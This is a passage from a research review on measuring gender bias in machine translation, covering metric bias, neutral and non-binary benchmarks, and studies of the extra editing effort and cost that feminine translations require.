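Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 such metrics on pairs of human translations that differ only in gender. Most of the pairs came from MT-GenEval, which is otherwise used to score translation systems. When the English left the gender open, most of the metrics gave the masculine translation a significantly higher score, though the difference was usually small. In a later test of the same kind, CometKiwi 22, a widely used metric, gave feminine Spanish translations on average 98.3% of the masculine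 score, and its larger successor, CometKiwi 23 XL, gave feminine French translations 90.3%.

Small differences in score matter when a developer uses a cutoff to filter translations. With a minimum score of 0.8 from the largest version, CometKiwi 23 XXL, 75% of the masculine Italian translations would pass and 63% of the feminine ones, although professional translators wrote both.

When the English does show the gender, one translation is right and the metric should score it higher. Zaranis and colleagues counted how often the metric didn't do this, treating ties as failures. When the gender cue was in the preceding sentence, they put that sentence before the source and a machine translation of it before the translation being scored. The table shows averages over eight languages.

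| Metric | Errors, cue in the sentence | Errors on women per error on men | Errors, cue in the sentence before | Errors on women per error on men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.7 | 19% | 6.7 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.9 | 14% | 4.9 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.8 | 24% | 7.0 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.2 | 28% | 1.6 |

The translated context lowered the total errors of most metrics, mainly by reducing errors on men. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the machine translation of the preceding sentence introduced masculine forms.

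A metric that scores both genders equally is not necessarily fair. Mistral 7B, a small language model prompted to grade translations, came close to parity on ambiguous sentences. But when the preceding sentence contained a gender cue, it gave both translations the same score in 85% of pairs, so it rarely distinguished the genders. GPT-4o gave equal scores in 38% of these pairs.

Evidence that the preference passes into translations is weaker. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 candidate translations of each ambiguous sentence and let a metric choose the best. They then counted matches with the feminine and masculine references, as in a swap count, and subtracted the masculine matches from the feminine ones. The result was −45.7 for TowerInstruct's ordinary output, −46.8 when CometKiwi 22 chose and −43.5 when CometKiwi 23 XXL chose. These shifts are small compared with the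 model's existing masculine default. They also don't fit the simple explanation that a metric passes on its own preference, because CometKiwi 23 XXL prefers masculine translations of ambiguous sentences more strongly than CometKiwi 22 does, but the translations it chose were less masculine.

### Correcting the grader

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, built a correction around an existing metric. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, looks for words in the source that fix a person's gender or leave it open, and then writes versions of the translation in the other genders. The metric scores the original and all the versions, while the language model gives the original a score of its own after comparing them. The last step combines the two scores. For an ambiguous sentence, the calculation is

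B = 5 × (highest metric score − lowest metric score)

w = B / (1 + B)

final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × metric's score

If the metric gives the masculine version 0.84 and the feminine one 0.80, B is 0.2 and w is one sixth. If the language model scored both versions equally, the gap would shrink by a sixth, from 0.04 to 0.033. The metric's scores get less weight the more they depend on gender.

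With CometKiwi 22 as the metric, the feminine score rose from 98.3% to 99.5% of the masculine score in Spanish and from 97.8% to 98.6% in French. On sentences with a clear gender, the combination scored the right translation higher in 74% of Hindi pairs, compared with 55% for CometKiwi 22 alone. Its agreement with human ratings of English–German translations also improved, from 0.743 to 0.812 on the study's combined measure, though a language model that graded by listing errors reached 0.830.

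The Spanish gain is larger than the formula would suggest for gaps of a few hundredths, and the language model's own scores were no fairer than the metric's, so part of the improvement remains unexplained. Over six languages, the language model's feminine scores averaged 98.3% of its masculine ones, compared with 98.5% for CometKiwi 22 and 99.4% for the combination. Some metrics stay poor after the correction. With MetricX 24 L, accuracy on Arabic pairs rose from 34% to 56%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

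### Grading when the evidence is in the voice

When only the recording shows a speaker's gender, an evaluator needs either the audio or a reference whose gender a person determined from it, as in MuST-SHE. Züfle and colleagues tested existing graders and graders they trained on speech, and none reliably preferred translations with the correct gender.

BLASER, a metric that takes audio, scored the correct translation higher in about 52% of the MuST-SHE pairs. SpeechQE, which also takes audio, did so in 31% to 37%. The text-only CometKiwi did better than both, at 55% to 62%, and better than guessing. Hints in the transcripts, such as the topic, may explain the difference.

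Scores below 50% don't necessarily mean a preference for the wrong gender, because ties count as failures. The judge that agreed best with human ratings overall was a speech language model trained further on such ratings and given both audio and transcript. It scored the right translation higher in only 6% to 8% of the pairs. Prompting the model without this extra training to attend to the voice did not consistently improve its results.

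The reasons differ between graders. Whisper's encoder keeps the speaker's gender, but SONAR, another speech encoder in the study, largely loses it because it learns to give similar representations to sentences with the same meaning. For now, a learned metric can't replace counting matches with correct and gender-swapped references in speech translation.

### What each kind of measure can detect

The WinoMT measures are based on the gender of one job title per sentence, so they don't cover sentences without one, such as "I was born in Mumbai". A system could translate every WinoMT sentence correctly and still use the masculine Italian "nato" for "born" when the speaker is a woman. Swap counts cover verbs, adjectives and articles as well as nouns, in sentences from real speech.

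Systems can also rank differently on different test sets. TowerLLM was more accurate than mBART for both genders in the MuST-SHE output that Rescigno and colleagues tagged by hand. On WinoMT, mBART was more accurate overall, although TowerInstruct did better on women (52% against 46%). The two studies may have used different versions of these models, but a ranking on template sentences about job titles does not reliably predict a ranking on talks.

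A swap count counts a masculine form as correct even if the system would have written it anyway. Comparing translations of paired sentences reveals this and requires only the English sentences and a program that can identify gender in the translations. Identifying gender directly also leaves fewer cases unscored than matching words against a reference does. Ambiguous sentences have no swaps to count, so describing how a system translates them requires a measure such as Prior Bias or entropy.

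Researchers can still use swap counts to largely distinguish a system's use of gender cues from its default gender, if they report segments with a cue in the words separately from those without one. Piazzolla and colleagues did this for commercial systems. Their figures show that these systems, like TowerPlus, have a strong masculine default but use cues fairly reliably, which a single overall score would have hidden.

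## Sentences for which neither gender is correct

A swap count needs a right and a wrong form for every annotated word. When a sentence such as "The professor helped the kid" doesn't specify gender, neither the masculine nor the feminine form is wrong, and a translation that shows no gender is also acceptable. For a non-binary person, who doesn't identify simply as a man or a woman, both forms may be wrong. Some non-binary people use the singular "they" in English, and some use new endings in Italian, such as an asterisk in place of the final vowel.

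### How two references misread neutral wording

Piergentili and colleagues give several Italian translations of a sentence about liking to be surrounded by one's friends. The masculine one is "Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici". A feminine reference would have "circondata", "dalle", "mie" and "amiche" instead, so a scoring program would look for four word pairs. The table shows what it would find in each translation.

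| Translation | How it avoids gender | Masculine | Feminine | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi piace essere circondato dai miei amici | It doesn't | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me | Rewording: "people who are friends" | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mi piace essere circondat* da* mie* amic* | New endings | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The second translation is neutral, but the program records a feminine form because "amiche" agrees with "persone" (people), which is a feminine noun whatever the people's gender. The program matches no words in the third translation, so the sentence doesn't count toward gender accuracy and lowers coverage, as if the system had mistranslated it.

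Punctuation can cause further errors. If the program strips the asterisks, "mie*" becomes "mie", the feminine form. *FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025), an English–French test set, uses the inclusive spelling "Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e" for a dietitian who is "they" in the English. A program that splits words at full stops would find "ce", "diététicien" and "reconnu", and record three masculine words.

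### A reference for each combination of genders

*GATE* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) presents a test set from Microsoft that treats both genders as correct. Linguists collected or wrote roughly 2,000 English sentences each for Spanish, French and Italian, all mentioning at least one person of unknown gender. They translated each sentence once for every possible combination of genders. "I know a Turk who lives in Paris" has two Italian references, one with "una turca" and one with "un turco", and a sentence with two such people normally has four. "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer" has only two, because the nurse and the lawyer are the same person.

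A program can't calculate accuracy from such references. Rarrick and colleagues built GATE to test rewriters, which are programs that take a translation in one gender and produce the other. A rewriter's output counts as correct only if it matches the other reference exactly, because changing only some of the words usually makes the sentence ungrammatical or changes its meaning. Rarrick and colleagues' rewriter was right in 91% to 97% of the cases it attempted, but it produced a correct alternative for only 27% to 50% of the sentences.

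This automatic test works only when the rewriter starts from one of GATE's own translations. Real systems word their translations differently, and some of their output shows no gender. To test the whole process, Rarrick and colleagues had people judge the Spanish output for 200 sentences. Their system offered 41% of the alternatives it should have, compared with 14% for a competing online service.

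Sentences that leave a person's gender open are also common in tests designed for known genders. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* found that about half of the source sentences in MT-GenEval mention at least one other person whose gender is open and whom the annotators had not marked. The two references normally differ only in the words about the marked person, so the score does not depend on how a system translates the others.

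GATE covers only masculine and feminine forms. Rarrick and colleagues say they left out non-binary forms for simplicity and were working with non-binary people to add them. Adding a neutral reference is easier when the target language is English. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) has feminine and masculine references for sentences in languages such as Turkish, and a third reference with singular "they" wherever that is accurate.

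### A third form for every word

NEO-GATE, a benchmark by Piergentili and colleagues, adds a third form to the Italian part of GATE, using new endings called neomorphemes. The two most popular sets in Italian are the asterisk and the schwa, which uses "ə" in the singular and "ɜ" in the plural. Since neither is standard, the references contain placeholders that a researcher can fill with any set of endings. The test has 841 sentences and 2,479 annotated words.

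One sentence is "The department chair said they might hire new professors". Its annotation lists four words in three forms each.

| English | Masculine | Feminine | Asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | il | la | l* |
| chair | direttore | direttrice | direttor* |
| new | nuovi | nuove | nuov* |
| professors | professori | professoresse | professor* |

Suppose a system writes "L* coordinator* del dipartiment* ha detto che potrebbero assumere nuov* professori". The program finds "l*", "nuov*" and "professori", three of the four annotated words, so coverage is 75%. Two of those three have neomorphemes, so accuracy is 67%. Coverage-weighted accuracy, the share of all annotated words found with a neomorpheme, is 50%.

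A system could raise these scores by putting asterisks everywhere, so the benchmark also counts misplaced neomorphemes, which are all the neomorphemes in the output minus the correct ones. The output above has four neomorphemes, two of them correct, so the count is two. One is a real mistake, because "dipartimento" (department) doesn't refer to a person. The other, "coordinator*", is a reasonable word for the chair and has the requested ending, but it isn't on the list. The count therefore overstates the errors of a system with a varied vocabulary.

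Piergentili and colleagues tested four language models, first with only an instruction to use the new endings. The last column appears to be the count per 100 annotated words.

| Model and endings | Coverage | Accuracy | Coverage-weighted accuracy | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asterisk | 57% | 75% | 43% | 46 |
| GPT-4, schwa | 47% | 60% | 28% | 73 |
| Mixtral, asterisk | 35% | 38% | 13% | 52 |
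| Llama 2, asterisk | 57% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 17 |
| TowerInstruct, asterisk | 78% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

TowerInstruct had the highest coverage because it ignored the instruction and wrote ordinary gendered Italian.

Examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 and Mixtral considerably. GPT-4's best coverage-weighted accuracy was 59%, with eight examples that each gave a masculine translation before the one with schwas. It still misplaced 47 neomorphemes per 100 annotated words, so about 44% of the neomorphemes it wrote were misplaced. Mixtral reached 49% at best. With a single example, it sometimes produced almost two misplaced neomorphemes per annotated word. For "They asked everyone to remain silent", it put a schwa on the verb "rimanere" (remain) and on the noun "silenzio" (silence).

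These scores mainly measure how well a model follows an unusual instruction. The sentences don't indicate that anyone in them uses the new endings, and without the instruction a gendered translation would be acceptable. FairTranslate comes closer to testing how systems treat a person who uses neither gendered form. It has 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, in masculine, feminine and inclusive versions. In some inclusive versions, a singular "they" or "their" refers to the worker, and the French reference has inclusive forms. Jourdan and colleagues tested four language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models almost never produced the French neutral pronoun "iel", even with a prompt designed to encourage it.

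### Rewording without new endings

A translator can also avoid gender with ordinary words. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) tests this for Italian, Spanish, German and Greek, with 1,500 sentences per language from the European Parliament. Half of the English sentences show the gender, and their translations should too. The rest should be translated neutrally, but most of their original translations are masculine, so scoring against those would reward a masculine default.

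Professional translators wrote a neutral version of every sentence, and in each language three of them worked independently on the same 200 sentences. For the Italian "i pensionati" (the pensioners, masculine), they wrote "le persone pensionate" (pensioned people), "chi percepisce una pensione" (those who receive a pension) and "le persone in pensione" (retired people). Their wordings were identical in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Matching against a list of neutral words, like the one in NEO-GATE, would miss most good translations.

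Savoldi and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as the judge. It marked each phrase about a person as masculine, feminine or neutral before giving a verdict on the sentence, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of 1,000 translations. They tested five open models, which had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it. The models labeled the sentences well, with F1 scores mostly around 0.9, and consistently used the right gender when the English showed it. But they often labeled a sentence neutral and then wrote a gendered translation, so the difficulty was apparently in writing neutral Italian or Greek, not in recognizing when to do so. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, did best overall.

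Jang and colleagues found that existing quality estimation metrics generally don't favour neutral translations enough when the English leaves gender open. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), a study of English and Polish, also found that standard translation metrics don't capture inclusive wording. In that study, a language model's ratings of inclusivity correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.52).

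### What systems write when gender is open

The most direct recent evidence comes from *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025). They wrote 510 short English sentences about people in 30 occupations, such as "The clever assistant finished the work". In February and March 2025, they translated the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch with DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and the small open model EuroLLM, and labeled each translation by hand.

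Across the systems, the masculine share averaged 74% in Spanish, 72% in Greek and 67% in German, with almost no neutral output. In Dutch, 60% to 75% of the translations were neutral. Most Dutch job titles have no feminine form in common use, and the researchers counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it for all genders. GPT-4o, which they also used to label the translations, labeled most of these nouns masculine. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.18 or lower for Dutch, compared with 0.52 to 0.80 for Spanish, on a scale where 0 is chance. The measured share of neutral output depends partly on who decides which nouns are neutral.

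Thirty of the sentences had "their", as in "The assistant finished their work". The table pools the translations from the four systems, which gives 120 per language.

| Target language | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 75% | 10% | 1% | 14% |
| German | 62% | 23% | 4% | 12% |
| Spanish | 80% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
| Dutch | 58% | 10% | 23% | 9% |

The pronoun "their" did not make the output more neutral, and in Dutch it made it less neutral, because systems often translated "their work" as "zijn werk" (his work). DeepL and Google Translate also sometimes translated "their" as a plural, turning a single firefighter into several. GPT-4o produced 21 of the 28 neutral Dutch translations.

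Hackenbuchner and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for all possible gender alternatives of the 30 basic sentences. The Spanish alternatives were 43% masculine and 39% feminine, and the Greek ones 47% and 50%. These figures show that the model can write feminine forms on request, but not that its default had weakened, because a request for every alternative should produce about as many masculine forms as feminine ones. In German, 16% of the alternatives were neutral.

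*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) contains 3,950 test items for translation into English from six languages whose pronouns don't show gender, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. Many items mention a man and a woman and then use a pronoun that could refer to either. For example, one Turkish item means "Sally and Adam are rivals. He or she runs faster." The table covers the items where a stereotype might influence the choice of gender.

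| System | he | she | they | one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 75% | 19% | 1% | 0.4% |
| NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) | 68% | 27% | 1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60% | 22% | 13% | 2% |
| SeamlessM4T | 57% | 27% | 6% | 0.1% |
| mBART | 51% | 39% | 3% | 0.2% |

In sentences about leadership, Google Translate chose "he" almost six times as often as "she". In sentences about traits that people associate with women, it still chose "he" 2.8 times as often.

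The correct answer in this test is "one", as in "One runs faster". Zahraei and Emami avoided "they" because it can also mean both people, and their table counts every "they" as a plural. But "they run faster" can be singular or plural, so some of the 13% counted as plural for GPT-4 may have been neutral singulars. The neutral share would then be higher than the table's 2%, though still small.

Further training on such items raised mBART's share of neutral pronouns in the test from 0.7% to 93%. General translation quality fell slightly in all six languages, and some of the translations are odd English, such as "The Duke and Duchess are on tour, one likes photography".

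### The case against two-gender scoring, and the reply

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Binary Gender*, argue that accuracy on masculine and feminine forms can't be extended to non-binary people. On this view, a benchmark like MuST-SHE, in which everyone is either a woman or a man, repeats the exclusion that a test of gender bias should detect. A system could score 100% for both women and men and still misgender every non-binary person in the texts it translates. The scoring can also discourage neutral wording by counting unmatched words as wrong.

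Chen and colleagues propose comparing translation quality across groups by putting 14 identity terms into the same English sentences and scoring the Chinese translations with COMET. In the sentences from published sources, the average over four models was about 82 for men and 81 for women, but 72 for "genderqueer" and 65 for "androgynous". The test also covers sexual orientation, so it is only partly about non-binary people. The lower scores may also come from rare words that the models can't translate, since quality improved significantly when the prompt constrained the translation of the identity term. Translating these words poorly still disadvantages the people they describe, but it is a different problem from choosing the wrong ending.

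Defenders of two-gender scoring can point to sentences where neutral wording loses information. In one speech in the European Parliament collection, the speaker says that "we women" suffer most in war zones. Asked for a neutral version, one Italian translator wrote "noi esseri umani più colpiti" ("we, the human beings most affected"), which no longer says that women suffer most. *GFG* (2024), a set of Italian tests that includes the original English–Italian version of this collection, says that models should not use neutral wording for people whose gender is known or relevant. For the woman born in Mumbai, a program can score the translation just by checking whether it uses "nata" or "nato".

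Italian also has no settled neutral form to use in a reference translation. Piergentili and colleagues found no complete set of rules for either the asterisk or the schwa, so they worked out the missing forms by analogy. The plural article alone has two competing schwa forms. GPT-4's coverage-weighted accuracy was 43% with the asterisk and 28% with the schwa, so a score can depend heavily on the choice of convention. Rewording suits formal texts better than conversation, and Piergentili and colleagues consider it arguably impossible for some words, such as "genitore" and "genitrice" (parent).

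The reply justifies counting swaps for people whose gender is known to be masculine or feminine, but the objection is right that this count doesn't measure gender bias in general. The reply also fails for people who have said which forms they use, because those forms are correct even if the language has no settled convention. A benchmark could score sentences about them with NEO-GATE's three-form lists, counting both the masculine and the feminine as swaps.

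## What swaps cost people who correct them

A woman who machine-translates her biography into Italian may have to change every masculine word about herself before she can use the translation, while a man with the same biography can often use it as it is. A swap rate measures the share of wrong words, but not the time or money needed to correct them. *What the Harm?* (2024) measured both, in what Savoldi and colleagues believe was the first experiment of its kind. Of the 105 earlier papers on gender in machine translation that they reviewed, only 24 relied on people to assess bias. Eighteen of those had people judge system output, five were surveys, and one was a project run with affected communities.

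### The editing experiment

Savoldi and colleagues ran English sentences through Google Translate and asked 88 people to correct the Italian, Spanish or German output, a task called post-editing. The researchers told participants the gender of the people in each sentence and asked them to make only essential corrections. Seventy-four participants were professional translators and 14 were Italian high-school students with good English.

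The five samples of 250 sentences came from MuST-SHE and MT-GenEval. In four samples, the English leaves the gender open. One person edited Google's translation towards feminine forms and another edited the same translation towards masculine forms, so the starting text can't explain a difference in effort. In the fifth sample, the English shows the gender, and each sentence has a "she" version and a "he" version, each with its own translation.

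The study recorded editing time and HTER, the number of words an editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved per 100 words of the corrected translation. Both depend heavily on who is editing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compared editors of specialised texts, translators had an average HTER of 8.0 and language-technology experts scored more than 10 points higher. Savoldi and colleagues therefore had each participant edit about 15 sentences towards the feminine and about 15 towards the masculine, in varying order. Nobody edited the same sentence twice, since the second attempt would have been easier.

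The table gives the totals for 250 sentences, with times in hours and minutes.

| Sample and editors | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | HTER, feminine | HTER, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, MT-GenEval, gender shown | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, MuST-SHE, gender open | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 226 | 58 |
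| Italian, MT-GenEval, gender open | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.5 | 5.5 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, MT-GenEval, gender open | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.9 | 5.8 | 242 | 93 |
| German, MT-GenEval, gender open | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.6 | 2.5 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, MT-GenEval, gender open, students | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.2 | 1.8 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 221 | 64 |

On average, feminine versions took 2.2 times as long to correct as masculine ones and had 3.2 times the edit rate. The differences were statistically significant in every sample. The paper's summary says four times the edits, which its own averages don't support.

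The gap between feminine and masculine translations was smallest where the English shows the gender, at 47 minutes of editing and 3 points of HTER. For the Italian MT-GenEval sentences that leave the gender open, the gap was 101 minutes and 11 points. A cue such as "she" therefore removes much of the extra work but not all of it. Even with a cue, editors changed 142 of the 250 feminine sentences, compared with 83 of the masculine ones.

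The time figures probably exaggerate how much longer feminine versions take to correct. The study counts a sentence that needed no change as zero seconds, although an editor had to read it. About 186 masculine sentences per sample went through unchanged, compared with 29 feminine ones. If approving a sentence takes ten seconds, the average times become 2:32 for feminine versions and 1:39 for masculine ones, a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 2.2.

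Savoldi and colleagues report that the gap in editing between feminine and masculine versions widens significantly with students, from 202% more for professionals to 636% more for students. But the gap in HTER was nearly the same, at 11.0 points for professionals and 11.4 for students, and the gap in time was about 100 minutes for both. Students corrected little except gender. In one sentence, for example, they left the clumsy "supervisionando" for "overseeing", which professionals replaced. Their masculine totals were therefore close to zero, which made the percentage gap huge. The absolute gaps are more informative, because their similarity suggests that the professionals' extra edits on feminine versions were also nearly all about gender.

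### One person, several edits

A Spanish translation of one MT-GenEval sentence begins "El doctor y algunos de los pacientes" ("The doctor and some of the patients"). An editor who wants masculine forms can leave this as it is, but one who wants feminine forms has to write "La doctora y algunas de las pacientes". That takes four edits in a twelve-word sentence, for an HTER of 33, even though the English mentions the doctor and the patients only once each.

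The published feminine reference for this sentence changed only the words for the doctor and left "algunos de los" masculine. A program that used it would have found two swaps, although an editor has to change four words. Savoldi and colleagues had a linguist revise such references before they compared scores with editing effort. The revisions affected 40 of the 250 Italian segments, 28 of the German ones and 15 of the Spanish ones.

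The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra editing comes from gendered words. Multiplying the HTER gap by the average output length gives the extra edits per feminine sentence. The table compares this figure with the number of gendered words in the reference.

| Sample (professional editors) | Gendered words per sentence | Extra edits per feminine sentence | Extra edits per gendered word |
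|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, MT-GenEval, gender shown | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Italian, MuST-SHE, gender open | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Italian, MT-GenEval, gender open | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
| Spanish, MT-GenEval, gender open | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| German, MT-GenEval, gender open | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.85 |

If Google Translate had made every gendered word masculine, the last column would be close to 1. It is about 0.8 where the English gives no cue to gender and 0.16 where it does. The swap counts of Piazzolla and colleagues (2022) show the same contrast.

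The estimate also bears on whether to count words or phrases. Counting words overstates the number of separate choices a system makes, but an editor has to correct each word by hand, so words are the better unit for measuring the editor's effort. Time is less regular than the number of edits. Changing "El" to "La" presumably takes less thought once an editor has noticed that "doctor" should be "doctora", and the correlation between extra time and extra edits across sentences was only 0.54.

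### From effort to money

Few people correct a translation into a language they don't know well, and many will pay a translator to do it. Savoldi and colleagues calculated what the professional edits to the three Italian samples would cost under two pricing schemes that translation companies use. Both schemes start from €0.09 per English word, and the samples averaged 5,629 words.

In the first scheme, the price depends on how much the translator had to change. An HTER of up to 10 costs 35% of the full rate, and one between 10 and 20 costs 40%. The average HTER was 10.9 for feminine versions and 4.6 for masculine ones:

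feminine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.40 = about €202.60

masculine: 5,629 × €0.09 × 0.35 = about €177.30

The customer who needs feminine forms pays about €25 more, or 14%. In the second scheme, the two sides agree on 35% of the full rate in advance, so both customers pay €177 and the translator gets no pay for the extra work on the feminine version.

Savoldi and colleagues treat the first scheme as paying the translator for the extra effort, but the pay rises by much less than the time. Across these three samples, feminine versions took 78% longer, or about 40% longer with ten seconds added for every unchanged sentence. The surcharge also applies only because the HTER of 10.9 is just above the limit of 10. If each sample were priced separately, only the Italian MT-GenEval sentences with open gender would cost more in the feminine. The other two samples, with an HTER of about 8, would cost the same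 for both genders, and the translator would again do the extra work unpaid.

Translators who earn less per hour on feminine versions also have a reason to correct them less. Savoldi and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test whether the quality of feminine versions suffers.

### Comparing effort with automatic scores

Savoldi and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores predict which sentences take a lot of effort to correct. For each sentence, they calculated the BLEU score of Google's output against the feminine reference and subtracted its score against the masculine reference. They also subtracted the masculine value from the feminine value for HTER and for seconds of editing per English word. Finally, they calculated the correlation between these differences across all the sentences, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation.

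If BLEU reflected the extra editing, the sentences with the lowest feminine scores would need the most of it, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The same should hold for COMET. TER, which counts edits as HTER does but against a reference translation, should have a strongly positive correlation.

| Difference between feminine and masculine scores | Correlation with extra edits | Correlation with extra time |
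|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| COMET | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| TER | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The correlations have the expected signs but are weak. A correlation of −0.19 means BLEU differences account for less than 4% of the variation in extra edits.

One cause is that BLEU and TER compare the output with a translation that someone wrote independently, so every difference in wording affects them. HTER compares the output with a corrected version of itself, in which most words stay the same. Suppose a system writes the masculine "selezionato" for an elected woman and the references have "eletta" and "eletto". The word matches neither reference, so the feminine and masculine BLEU scores are the same, but an editor has to change it. Even when the system chooses the same word as the reference, a wrong ending lowers BLEU more if the surrounding words also match.

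The experiment's design also weakens the correlations. Different people edited the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence, and some editors change more than others for reasons unrelated to gender. These differences even out over 250 sentences but add noise to each sentence's result, so even a perfect automatic measure would have correlated imperfectly with the extra edits.

BLEU was poor at picking out the sentences that needed extra work, but it did separate the samples with much extra work from those with little. The Italian sample with gender cues had a BLEU gap of 2.0 points and an HTER gap of 3.0, and MuST-SHE had gaps of 6.4 and 4.9. In the three MT-GenEval samples with open gender, the BLEU and HTER gaps were 9.2 and 11.0 for Italian, 11.0 and 9.1 for Spanish, and 10.2 and 13.1 for German. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.87, though with only five samples this is a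 rough indication.

Savoldi and colleagues also argue that automatic metrics understate the gender gap. In the Italian MT-GenEval sample with open gender, BLEU was 23% lower for feminine versions, while professionals made 202% more edits to them. This comparison is less convincing than the correlations because the percentages start from different baselines. The masculine BLEU score was 39.8 out of 100, mostly for reasons unrelated to gender, while the masculine edit rate (HTER) was close to its minimum of zero.

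None of these tests included gender accuracy or the swap rate, so they don't show that swap counts fail to reflect the burden of correcting swaps. The estimate of extra edits per gendered word suggests that swap counts would do better than BLEU, at least for averages. Like BLEU, they would miss unmatched words such as "selezionato". The MuST-SHE sample can't show how much that matters, because Savoldi and colleagues kept only sentences in which Google's output contained at least one of the listed words.

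### Errors that editors miss

In the experiment, editors knew to check gender and which one to aim for. Outside a laboratory they may miss the error, which then takes no editing time but stays in the text. *Sesgos invisibles* ("Invisible biases"; Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano, 2025) analysed the work of 29 professional translators and post-editors who corrected Spanish translations of news from the European Medicines Agency. The instructions asked for publishable quality and didn't mention gender. Each text existed as a raw DeepL translation, a corrected DeepL translation and a human translation, and participants didn't know which kind they had.

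DeepL had used masculine titles such as "director ejecutivo" for the agency's executive director, Emer Cooke, who is a woman, and three editors left them unchanged. The paper reports these editors as 30%, which would fit a group of ten but not all 29 people. About ten would have received the DeepL version if the researchers had divided the three versions evenly. Two of the three editors had taught themselves post-editing and one had no training in it. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano recommend training for this reason, although three people are too few to show that it would help.

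All 29 participants kept "expertos" for a group of experts. Guides to inclusive Spanish recommend "especialistas", which has one form for both genders, but the masculine plural is standard for mixed groups. A swap count wouldn't include "expertos" as an error.

### Beyond one system and two genders

No published study appears to have repeated Savoldi and colleagues' experiment, so its figures describe Google Translate as it was in about 2024. Savoldi's team left out chatbots because most translators and users still relied on dedicated translation systems. The figures may not carry over to language models, though these can also have a strong masculine default, as in the output that Rescigno and colleagues tagged. Every sentence in the experiment also contained words that mark gender, as a biography or a CV would. In a text with few such words, the extra cost per page would be much lower.

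Professional translators also stood in for ordinary users, who might overlook errors or need a dictionary to fix them. Savoldi and colleagues expect correcting translations to be a greater burden for such users. The students' results are weak evidence on this point because the students had good English, spoke Italian natively and worked faster than the professionals.

The experiment left out editing towards forms that are neither masculine nor feminine, because editors differ in how well they know these forms. *Faster, but not less demanding* (2025) studied that task with twelve language professionals, who either translated three English texts about non-binary people into German or corrected machine translations of them. They used neutral rewording in one text, inclusive characters in another and a newly invented system of endings in the third. Correcting was usually faster than translating,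 but the participants generally found both mentally demanding.

If no one corrects a mistranslated pronoun for a non-binary character in a television series, viewers are left with the error. *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns* (Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem, 2026) examined the subtitles of the Netflix series *Sex Education*, in which a character called Cal uses "they". The translation system ModernMT turned all 19 cases of "they" as a subject into a Dutch plural, as though Cal were several people. In a survey about pronouns for non-binary people in general, 77 respondents rated this plural significantly lower than the two Dutch alternatives, "die" and "hen".

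Respondents also watched a 90-second scene with one of the three pronouns in its subtitles, and their ratings did not differ significantly between pronouns. That comparison covered only 46 people because many others couldn't remember which pronoun they had read, and ten of the 46 had seen the plural. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect, or the wrong pronoun may bother viewers less in a scene than in a questionnaire.

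Software could make swaps easier to correct without changing the translation system. Fairslator, described in Měchura's *The past and future of Fairslator* (2026), detects where an English text leaves someone's gender open, asks the user about it and rewrites the translation accordingly. The version now in development is meant to offer editors rewrites that they can accept or reject with one click, so changing "El doctor" to "La doctora" would no longer take two edits. Měchura gives no measurements of the time this would save.
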